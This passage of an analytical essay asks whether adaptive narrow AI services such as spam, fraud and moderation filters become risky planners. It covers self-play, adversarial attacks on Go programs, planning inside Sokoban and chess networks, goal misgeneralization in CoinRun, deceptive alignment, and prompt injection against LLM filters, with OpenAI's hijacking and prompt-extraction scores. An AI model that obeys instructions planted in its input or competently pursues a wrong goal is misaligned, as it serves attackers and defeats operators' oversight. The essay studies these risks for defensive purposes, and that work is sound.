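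A window of recent rows also loses old patterns. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spam campaign that stops, is replaced by another, and returns after its examples have left the window. In tests on synthetic data, a frozen model using the window was between 17% and 51% accurate just after an old pattern returned. The same model was at least 99% accurate when given stored rows from the pattern's earlier appearance. The paper's method keeps old sets of rows and reuses whichever set best predicts the latest labels. It beat the simple window on 24 of 29 real streams. If spammers do rotate through old tricks, as Goodman and colleagues suspected, a filter that learns from recent rows would need to store old ones too.

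In both studies, software outside the model chooses the rows, so the adaptation is only partly inside the deployed model. An operator can read the rows, delete a bad one or restore an earlier set. The memory AdA builds up during its attempts is harder to inspect, edit or restore because it consists of activity inside the network.

### What a weekly retrained filter lacks

Suppose developers retrain a spam filter every Monday on the previous week's mail. Within that week, a given kind of message nearly always has the same label, so training can store the answers in the weights, as it could in a bandit task where the left arm was better in every training episode. That pattern shifts between training runs, so neither the run before the shift nor the one after it rewards the filter for coping with the change.

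The filter also gets no feedback as input. Training it on ten years of mail at once would expose it to many shifts, but a filter that receives only the message often wouldn't have enough information to identify which year's tricks were current. Wang's network likewise couldn't find the better arm without receiving its rewards as input. To make the filter learn at run time, developers would have to train it on sequences from many different periods, each combining recent labelled messages with a new one, and then supply recent labelled messages after release.

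Ten years of weekly shifts would provide about 520 tasks, far below Raventós's threshold, although a threshold for eight-number regression is weak evidence of how many tasks email would need. Developers could get many more tasks by simulating shifts, as Helli's team did, or by treating each customer as a separate task. For example, a payment company with a million merchants would have a million slightly different fraud tasks.

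Those tasks might not be the right ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers use "task diversity" to mean both the number of tasks of one type and the number of types. Raventós varied only the number of tasks of one type. A million merchants who all face card testing would add many tasks but few types, and an opponent who invents a new type of fraud tests whether the model was trained on enough types. AdA's trouble with tools suggests that a model may fail that test.

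An ordinary retraining pipeline is therefore unlikely to produce a run-time learner by accident. But an operator who wants one can install a model that someone else trained. Large language models acquired in-context learning from ordinary text, without anyone designing the training for it, and tabular models can now learn in context from payment data and sensor readings. The experiments make the deliberate reading of premise 4 quite plausible, but they support the accidental reading much less.

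### Learning in context without an internal objective

A model can learn in context without being a learned optimizer. The player who pulls the left arm three times and then decides is following a short, fixed rule whose input is a record of recent results. Ridge regression is also a fixed formula.

Some researchers suspect that transformers do something closer to optimization. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence builds a small temporary model of that sequence and improves it by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. In the example with slope 5, gradient descent could start from a slope of 0 and repeatedly apply

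new slope = old slope + 0.1 × (sum of error × x over the examples).

The slope moves to 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375, approaching 5. The paper shows that a simplified transformer could in theory carry out this kind of procedure while processing its input, and uses Hubinger's term "mesa-optimization" for it. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites several experiments in which transformers trained on random regression problems seemed to learn gradient descent.

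Raventós and colleagues thought more experiments were needed to establish that trained transformers match these theoretical designs. Good predictions are not enough, because a formula and a long enough series of small steps can produce the same answer. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition under which a transformer with a single simplified layer learns to perform gradient descent. It finds that without this condition the trained model generally does something else, and that even a model that learns gradient descent recovers the true pattern only if a further condition holds.

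If the account is right, such a model has an internal objective of fitting the examples in its current input, and it searches over the settings of a temporary model to do so. Hubinger's definition concerns a search over outputs or plans, so this fits the definition only loosely at best. The objective would also be about as narrow as that of Drexler's translator.

Agents trained by reward are a more worrying case, because they act in order to learn. Wang and colleagues gave a network 11 arms, one of which gave a low reward that revealed which of the others gave the highest. The network learned to pull that arm once and then switch to the best one. AdA similarly tries out combinations of objects before it settles on a solution. But the Adaptive Agents Team supplies each task's goal as part of the input, and AdA uses its attempts to work out the hidden rules. It therefore learns at run time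 how to reach a goal it was given, rather than acquiring a new one.

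## Self-play and co-evolution: whether opponents drive open-ended capability

AdA's developers had to supply it with a pool of 25 billion tasks. Opponents can supply new tasks without a designer, because each improvement on one side gives the other side a harder problem. If this never stopped, an arms race with spammers might turn a narrow spam filter into a much more general system. But it might only produce a filter that works against current spammers.

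Researchers have studied such contests in two main forms. In co-evolution, two populations adapt to each other, as hosts and parasites do. In self-play, a model trains against copies or earlier versions of itself.

### Contests that produced new abilities

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) worked on sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons, each of which swaps the items at two positions if they are in the wrong order. For 16 items, the best network known in 1962 used 65 comparisons, and by 1969 researchers had reduced this to 60.

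Hillis simulated a population of 65,536 candidate networks. In each generation, the half that sorted the most test cases survived, recombined and mutated. The best network this produced had 65 comparisons. Hillis then let the test cases evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and it scored a point for every case that a neighbouring network failed to sort. The best network now had 61 comparisons. (Evolution had a head start in both versions, because every network began with 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share.)

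The parasites helped in two ways. They kept finding hard test cases, whereas ordinary ones soon became too easy to separate good networks from mediocre ones. They also concentrated on whichever imperfect design had become common, which kept the population from settling on it.

The winner was still a fixed list of comparisons that did no reasoning about the items it sorted. Unlike a spam filter, a sorting network can also reach a point where no parasite can beat it, because a network that sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 items.

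Self-play has produced strong results in board games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and within 24 hours was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. But this general training method produces narrow players. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

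OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is better evidence that a contest can lead to new kinds of behaviour. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored 1 when all were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Touching the objects earned no reward.

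At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before hiding. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers were climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter, which the simulator's physics happened to allow. The hiders responded by locking every box they were not using.

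A standard run took 132 million games to reach the locked ramps, played over 34 hours at about 1,080 games a second. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never got that far. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the space of strategies was bounded and that a seventh stage was unlikely.

They then tested whether the agents had learned anything more widely useful by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than agents that started from scratch on three of the tasks. On a task that involved building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly, even though their earlier training had included millions of games of building shelters.

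Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses together with the two-legged walkers that had to cross them. The program kept altering the courses, trained a walker on each, and moved a walker to another course if it did better there than the current one. This solved many courses that could not be solved by training on them directly or on gradually harder versions of them. Progress on one course sometimes depended on a skill learned on another, which suggests that a contest needs varied problems as well as pressure to improve.

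### Going round in circles

An agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs to the player in each row are:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the first version of an agent always plays rock, self-play will replace it with one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first.

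Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that every game of the kind in their title is the sum of two parts. One is a ladder of skill, where each player v has a rating f(v) and

payoff to v against w = f(v) − f(w).

The other part of the game is cyclic, so each player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Self-play works well when the transitive part, where players can be ranked by skill, dominates.

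When both parts matter, an agent can get worse while winning every round. Suppose the payoff is the difference in skill plus the entry in the table, and the first version of the agent plays rock with a skill of 3.5. A second version that plays paper with a skill of 3 beats it, because 3 − 3.5 + 1 = 0.5. A third version that plays scissors with a skill of 2.5 beats the second by the same margin, as does a fourth that plays rock with a skill of 2 against the third. The fourth version loses to the first by 1.5, because both play rock and only the difference in skill counts.

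Training against all earlier versions prevents this. To beat all three of its predecessors, the fourth version would need a skill above 3.5 whichever move it played, which is higher than any of theirs. In games about dividing limited resources among several contests, Balduzzi and colleagues found that training against a population of past agents greatly outperformed plain self-play.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) turned this reasoning into a theorem. If the players at one level of skill only beat one another in cycles, a newcomer that beats a population as large as that level must come from a higher one. The researchers also proposed that cycles are most common among middling players and rare among the strongest, so a diagram of the game looks like a spinning top. They found this shape in nine real games. Go contains a cycle of at least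 2^1000 strategies, but they expected such long cycles to involve weak play.

The hypothesis is about games that people enjoy, which offer both a sense of progress and a variety of styles. Spam is not designed to be enjoyable, so there is less reason to expect a similar progression of skill in it.

### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

Go fits the spinning-top picture less well than expected. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and took less than 14% as much computation to train. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, but it lost to human amateurs.

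KataGo is far better than those amateurs on average, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues require every player on a higher level to beat every player on a lower one, so strictly all three belong on the same level. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents showed no sign of this cycle.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each. KataGo's developer had created the first by adding positions from known attacks to the program's training. For the other two, the researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different kind of network.

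| Program | Positions searched per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with defensive training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more defensive training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against opponents that had stopped training. KataGo's defensive training stopped all losses to the original opponent, and the program trained over the nine rounds could beat every earlier attacker. Such defences are therefore more useful to an operator whose opponents mostly reuse old attacks than to one whose opponents can keep training.

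Most of the successful opponents exploited variants of one mistake about a shape of stones, a mistake that people can easily explain to a novice. The programs apparently learned to handle each variant without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots may never expose the blind spots.

More search at run time protected the program better against some attackers than others. One new opponent won 81% of games when the program from the nine rounds searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round still won 42% when the program searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against more varied attackers, or using a defence that updates while opponents are still learning. The second would bring adaptation closer to the deployed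 system, as premise 4 predicts, but they did not test it.

### Programs that evolve against their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found more general improvement in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote and edited the warriors, and software kept those that fought best.

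The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. The researchers then ran multi-round contests in which each new warrior fought all the earlier champions. Later champions did better against human-written warriors they had not trained against, and one beat or tied 84.5% of them. Training against all earlier champions produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than training against only the latest one.

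Progress slowed over the rounds, partly because each new champion made up a smaller share of the growing list of opponents. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed different. The adaptation took place in the loop that produced the warriors, much as it does when developers retrain a filter on both old and new spam, and a finished warrior runs no language model.

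### Language models that set their own problems

Language models can also train on problems they set themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model invents small programming tasks and solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. *SPIRAL* (2025) instead uses self-play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on the same four-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests was 42.6 before self-play, 46.4 after Absolute Zero and 47.0 after SPIRAL. SPIRAL's gain is some of the best evidence that a contest can improve skills outside it. However, the starting model had not been trained to answer questions, so part of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly.

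Such gains often don't last. Another method, R-Zero, reached 49.1 but typically levelled off or got worse after three rounds. Li and colleagues found that its problem-setter was rewording old questions, such as turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. When they gave the problem-setter a memory of past questions and compared questions by how they are solved, the score kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6.

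In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds on 3,323 theorems, using software to check every proof. Their problem-setter earned rewards for hard but solvable problems, and it learned to produce needlessly complicated ones. Eventually, over 80% of its problems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Adding a third role, a guide that scored problems for clarity and relevance, prevented this. With the guide, the model, which has seven billion parameters, solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion. The comparison favours the small model, because it had practised on those same theorems throughout self-play, while the large one had four attempts at each.

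*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that self-play stayed stable under every reward tested when a strict filter controlled which invented tasks entered training, and under none of them without the filter. A rising score can also hide losses elsewhere. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites work in which repeated self-training raised the target score while answers became less varied and performance on unfamiliar problems fell.

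*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), found that most studies concern subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Software can't check in the same way whether a post is harassment. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) comes closer to the problem of a filter, since it trains a detector of false statements against a text generator that evolves to produce harder examples, in a field with no ready-made checker.

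### Conditions for growth in spam, fraud and moderation

The successful contests generally had four things in common. Either both sides learned in the same loop, or one side learned while the other kept setting new tests. There were many possible strategies, each game took little enough compute that millions could be played, and training included past opponents or problems. Hide-and-seek succeeded without an explicit archive of opponents, so memory may not always be necessary. The problem-setting experiments also had a reliable judge.

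| Condition | Spam | Payment fraud | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn in one loop | No, each side sees different results | No, and labels arrive weeks late | No, and policies also change |
| Large strategy space | Yes | Partly, since thieves control only some features | Yes, if readers still understand the post |
| Cheap repeated play | Many messages, few reliable labels | No | Many posts, costly judgments |
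| Memory of past opponents | Yes, if the operator keeps old mail | Partly, since blocked payments have no outcome | Yes, but old labels may follow old rules |

The largest difference between self-play and spam filtering is that spammers and filter operators don't share a training loop. In hide-and-seek, both teams learn the result of every game immediately, and neither can stop playing. A spammer who keeps losing to one provider can move to another or take up a different fraud. An operator can stop improving a filter once the remaining errors cost less than further work. Either decision removes the pressure on the other side to improve.

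Repeated play is also much slower in fraud. The payment data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied contained roughly 360 frauds a day. If each counts as one game, matching the 132 million games that led to locked ramps would take about 1,000 years. Spam has no shortage of games, but people never label most messages.

Memory is the easiest condition for operators to meet. They can keep old attacks and test each new model against all of them, even if they give recent data more weight in training. Results from Core War suggest that this would make a filter more general as well as prevent old attacks from working again.

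An operator could create the missing loop by simulating the spammers. Many rounds of play would then be easy to run, and the labels would be immediate because the simulator would record which messages it generated as spam. The filter would learn to beat the simulated spammers, but it could still miss a lot if they never tried the right tactics, as the Go programs did despite their strength.

### Frontier models on both sides

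Attackers and defenders now both have access to language models that can write, plan and use software. Kumar and colleagues describe an arms race already under way in cybersecurity. With these models, the two sides no longer have to develop their abilities by competing with each other. A fraud team and the fraudsters it is trying to stop can both install a model that learned to read and reason from general training. Each new release may improve both sides at once, by an amount that has little to do with their contest.

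Even a capable language model does much better with feedback. In Core War, sets of eight warriors that the model wrote without testing together beat 22.1% of the human warriors. When the model could revise warriors through repeated battles, the evolved specialists together beat 89.1%. An operator who limits how many test messages a stranger can send therefore slows down even an attacker with a very capable model.

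A defender can simulate both attack and defence in private. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacking and a defending language model in alternation. The defending model became about as safe as those from competing methods and kept its general usefulness, but the attacks became less varied over time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that an attacking model trained alone settled on a few themes, while one trained together with its defending model kept a wider range. Both results may depend on the training methods, so a defender should measure the variety of its simulated attacks rather than assume it.

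Training both the attacker and the defender takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. A real attacker only has to train the attack, and in Go some new opponents needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program they beat.

Services built on the same few models could also share weaknesses. The opponent Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo could beat some other Go programs without further training. If a thousand companies build their fraud checks on one model, a disguise that works against one company may work against most of them, and they would all need to fix it at the same time.

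## Whether run-time reasoning makes a narrow service less safe

A fraud check built on a frontier model can reason about each case. According to premise 5, such a service has hazards that learned heuristics lack. Whether that is true depends on what the model does at run time. People call at least four things "adaptive", and they differ in whether anyone can see the objective, how much the model can affect, and how it fails on unfamiliar inputs.

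| What the deployed model does | Is its objective visible? | How far can it act? | How does it fail on unfamiliar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons under a written policy | Mostly, because people wrote the policy | One label per item | Falls back on rules from its training, or follows instructions inside the item |
| Learns from examples in its input | Partly, because people can read the examples | Usually one prediction per case | Copies examples that are wrong or out of date |
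| Plans toward a goal represented in the network | No, researchers have to infer it | Any sequence of moves its task allows | May pursue the wrong goal competently |
| Applies a general model to a narrow job | Partly, because the instructions are visible but the effects of training are not | Whatever its operator connects it to | Repeats errors that other services on the same model also make |

A system can fit more than one row. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons under a written policy and is also a general language model that OpenAI trained further for one job. The mildest case is probably a frozen model that learns from recent labelled payments, because its examples are visible and it produces only a prediction. Premise 5 is much more plausible for planning, which is what worried Hubinger and colleagues.

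### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. Nobody had programmed it to plan or given it a model of how moves change the board.

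The researchers trained linear probes, which are very small classifiers used to predict one fact from a network's internal activity. One set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off each square. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone. When drawn as arrows, their predictions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

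The network built several of these routes at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, it first formed a promising route that would not have worked, then replaced it with a longer one that did. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the extra computation improved its plans.

To test whether the plans controlled the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the way to go. The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% for random alterations of the same size. Alterations meant to make it push a box the long way worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32%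 for random ones.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban network plans. Some of its channels store future pushes, one direction per channel, and the connections between channels encode how each push changes a box's position. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can take over.

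This is planning, but it may not meet Hubinger's definition of a learned optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Bush and colleagues found plans inside the network and examples of it apparently revising bad ones, but they did not identify a separate internal score that ranks the plans. They also left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

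### Look-ahead in chess networks

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for something similar in Leela's network when it played without search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly, such as by removing a piece, and copied the network's resulting activity on one square into its processing of the original board.

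Replacing the activity in one of the later layers at the square where Leela would move a piece after the opponent's reply reduced the odds of the right first move enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. Doing the same at the most influential of the 61 other squares would have taken it down only to about 37%. A probe could also read the later move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

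The puzzles were unusually hard. The experiment also followed just one line of play, so it did not test whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

The searchless player that Ruoss and colleagues trained might do the same. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. Jenner and colleagues point out that its design and strength resemble Leela's.

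### Why closed tasks can still produce planners

Sokoban has no opponent, its rules never change, and the agent trained on one fixed set of levels. Training still produced a planner, so a stable distribution is not enough to make heuristics sufficient, and planning does not require open-ended or hostile inputs. This weakens the link the argument draws between such inputs and learned optimizers. An operator who restricts a service's inputs may still get a model that plans.

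The result fits Hubinger and colleagues' more general argument about variety. Even a fixed collection of levels can contain too many arrangements for a network to store an answer to each. In both Sokoban and chess, a good move also depends on what happens several moves later. A spam filter gives one label, with no later moves to plan for, so training is much less likely to reward planning, even though spammers keep changing their messages. Planning is more likely to develop in a driving model, which has to choose a path through traffic.

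Hubinger and colleagues suggested another way opponents could matter. Humans often act as optimizers, so a model that predicts them may need to represent how an optimizer works, and might reuse that representation to do optimization of its own. A fraud model might do this when it works out what a thief will try next. This idea is speculative, and none of the Sokoban or chess experiments tested it.

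They also expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The Sokoban agent's design dates from that year, and its planning, whatever one calls it, did not need a large model. Its internal layers are eight by eight, like the board, with 32 channels each.

### The moved coin

A planner in a narrow service is a hazard mainly if it plans toward the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The agents that chased a yellow gem instead of a line are one example, and the best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun.

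In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trained on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and collecting it was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

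Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels. Their trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes were probably accidents on the way to the right-hand wall. When it reached the wall without the coin, it sometimes kept jumping there with the coin in view behind it.

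Training also did not give the agent one consistent wrong goal. During training, a second component called a critic estimated how promising each situation was. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's ratings would have got it wrong.

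In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents still collected far more than they could use. A payment company could have a similar problem if it trained a model when disputes were a good guide to fraud and kept using it after they no longer were.

All these agents were ordinary feedforward networks, and the researchers say their work does not demonstrate learned optimization. Simple heuristics could produce the same behaviour, as with the yellow gem, so premise 5 has to depend on the claim that planners pursue a wrong goal more competently.

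### Training on cases that reveal the wrong goal

Once developers know about the coin problem, they can remedy it with small changes to training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was also enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

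Developers who have not noticed the problem need a method that finds such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss them. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. If each maze is scored from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average could easily produce this mouse.

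They propose training on the agent's regret instead:

regret in a maze = best possible score in that maze − the agent's score.

An adversarial program looks for mazes where regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program supplies mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse scores zero until it learns to look for the cheese. The researchers prove that if an agent's regret on mazes chosen this way is within some small distance of the lowest possible, its score is within the same distance of the best score on any mixture of the mazes the program could have chosen.

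Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two of the three games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked for CoinRun does not generalize. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most advanced method worked in all three games at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but only when given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

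The method assumes that developers can create the revealing cases and reward the right behaviour in them. When they can, training against an adversary makes an agent safer. Real spammers do part of this work by searching for messages that a filter's rule lets through but that the filter was meant to block. However, the operator learns of these messages only after some have reached users.

Armstrong and colleagues used a different method, which explored 50 of the changed levels without reward and then produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, either reaching the coin or reaching the right side of the level. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary, but asking a person one well-chosen question is an attractive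 idea for services whose labels arrive late or not at all.

### One general model behind many services

Drexler's services were safer partly because they were separate and each had limited abilities. Both properties can disappear even without a learned optimizer, because it is cheaper to build many services on one general model.

The main criticism of Drexler's 2019 picture, at least as many readers understood it, is that training a separate model for every task is wasteful. Suppose 100 services would each cost £50 million to train from scratch, or £5 billion in total. If one general model costs £1 billion and adapting it to each service costs £1 million, the total is £1.1 billion. A few companies are then likely to train the general models that everyone else adapts.

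Drexler agreed in 2023 that language models were very different from anything the 2019 report anticipated, but thought that the services model still fitted them well. Developers can use further training and prompts to focus a general model on one job, such as translating, summarizing or writing code. On this view, general ability makes specialized services easier to build. Drexler was less comfortable with how readily language models can act out a character with dangerous goals when prompted.

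The reply seems right about what a service normally does, but it changes what limits the service. A model trained only to read postcodes cannot write a phishing email, because it has never learned to write. A general model used to read postcodes may well be able to write one, and only its instructions, further training and surrounding software prevent it from doing so. An operator who later gives it access to email expands what the service can do without any new training.

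Services that share a model are also more likely to fail together. Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If they use separate models with independent faults, there is about a 10% chance that at least one service is faulty, and almost no chance that all ten are. If they share one model, and any fault would be in that model, there is a 1% chance that all ten are faulty. The expected number of faulty services is the same, but when the model is shared, people may have no working service to switch to.

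However, general models cost more to run, so operators of busy services want to compress them into smaller, specialized ones, as NVIDIA now suggests for driving. Compression could remove some unneeded abilities, though the smaller model may retain the original's faults. When many services share a few general models, a developer can also fix a fault once for all of them, provided that each operator tests the new version before using it.

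Hubinger's worst case, deceptive alignment, is also easier to imagine in a general model. It occurs when a learned optimizer satisfies the training objective only as a means to some other goal. To do that, the optimizer must represent the training objective, and a Sokoban network is trained only on Sokoban boards. A large language model has learned a great deal from its training text about how developers train and test AI. Adapting the model to a narrow job does not remove this knowledge, though having it does not make the model deceptive.

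### Instructions inside the input

A language model used as a spam filter receives both its operator's instructions and the message as text, and may follow instructions that the sender put in the message. A spammer can lower a message's score in a conventional filter, but can't use the message to give the filter a different task. The language model's weakness comes with its ability to follow written instructions, which also makes it easy to adapt.

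Training a model to apply policies doesn't necessarily help it resist users who try to override its instructions. OpenAI compared both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard with the general models it built them from, in tests where a user's message conflicted with instructions of higher authority. In one test, the user tried to make the model say "access granted", which its instructions forbade unless a secret condition was met. Higher scores mean better resistance.

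| Test | 120b, before | 120b, after | 20b, before | 20b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting "access granted" hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withholding a phrase the developer forbade | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Keeping the developer's password secret | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
| Keeping the system's instructions secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

Policy training lowered the score in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered six tests at both model sizes. (One of OpenAI's column headings names the larger model twice, and the second mention presumably refers to the smaller one.) OpenAI does not know why the scores fell. It ran these tests in chat, a use it advises against for these models, so the results do not measure how often a manipulative post could cause gpt-oss-safeguard to assign the wrong label.

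The damage a planted instruction can cause depends on what the model can do. If the model can only choose between "allowed" and "not allowed", the instruction achieves no more than a good disguise would against an ordinary classifier. An attacker has much more to gain if an assistant that reads email can also send it or add tasks to someone's list. An operator can therefore keep this weakness fairly small by giving the model no tools and accepting only a label from it.

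### When reasoning is the safer choice

A reasoning model's safety should be compared with that of the usual alternative, a set of heuristics that also fails. For example, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined 8,648 hard chess puzzles in which heuristics in Leela's network overrode a winning move that an intermediate layer had found. The main cause was a learned preference for safe-looking moves, and 87.3% of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece.

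The network's estimate of its winning chances favoured the right move in 97.0% of these puzzles. When the researchers weakened its bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. A rule that works well in most games failed in rare positions, much as a filter's rules fail on unfamiliar messages. The service would have been better if it had given more weight to its planning.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that competent pursuit of the wrong goal may be worse than incompetence, which risks only accidents. The argument is persuasive for a powerful agent that could resist its operators. But most of the danger from a robotaxi is accidents, and a car that can interpret an unusual scene correctly should have fewer of them.

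Reasoning can also be easier to inspect than heuristics, as with a policy-reading model that explains its labels. Researchers could also read and change the Sokoban network's plans, but they had to guess in advance which concepts to look for, which is much easier on a board of 64 squares than in a city street.

Written reasoning is useful for oversight only if it is connected to the decision. In several driving models, the written reasoning has little effect on steering, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's explanations can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it received. Operators can check for this connection with the kind of editing test that Manalu and colleagues ran on driving models.

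Limits on what the model can do affect the comparison even more. Suppose a service handles a million cases a day, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar, and each error costs £10. Heuristics get 500 of the unfamiliar cases wrong and a reasoning model gets 100 wrong, so reasoning saves £4,000 a day. Suppose reasoning also introduces a rare failure that heuristics don't have. If the model can only produce labels and someone notices the failure within a day, it produces at most a million wrong labels, which cost £10 million. Reasoning is still better if this happens less than once in about seven years. If the same model could move money and lose £1 billion, the failure would have to be rarer than once in nearly 700 years, and no operator could establish that by testing.

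A separate check can reduce both figures, provided it does not share the model's weaknesses. A fixed rule that blocks any payment above a limit works regardless of the reasoning that led to the payment. But if the check is a second copy of the same language model, a message that misleads the first copy may well mislead the second.
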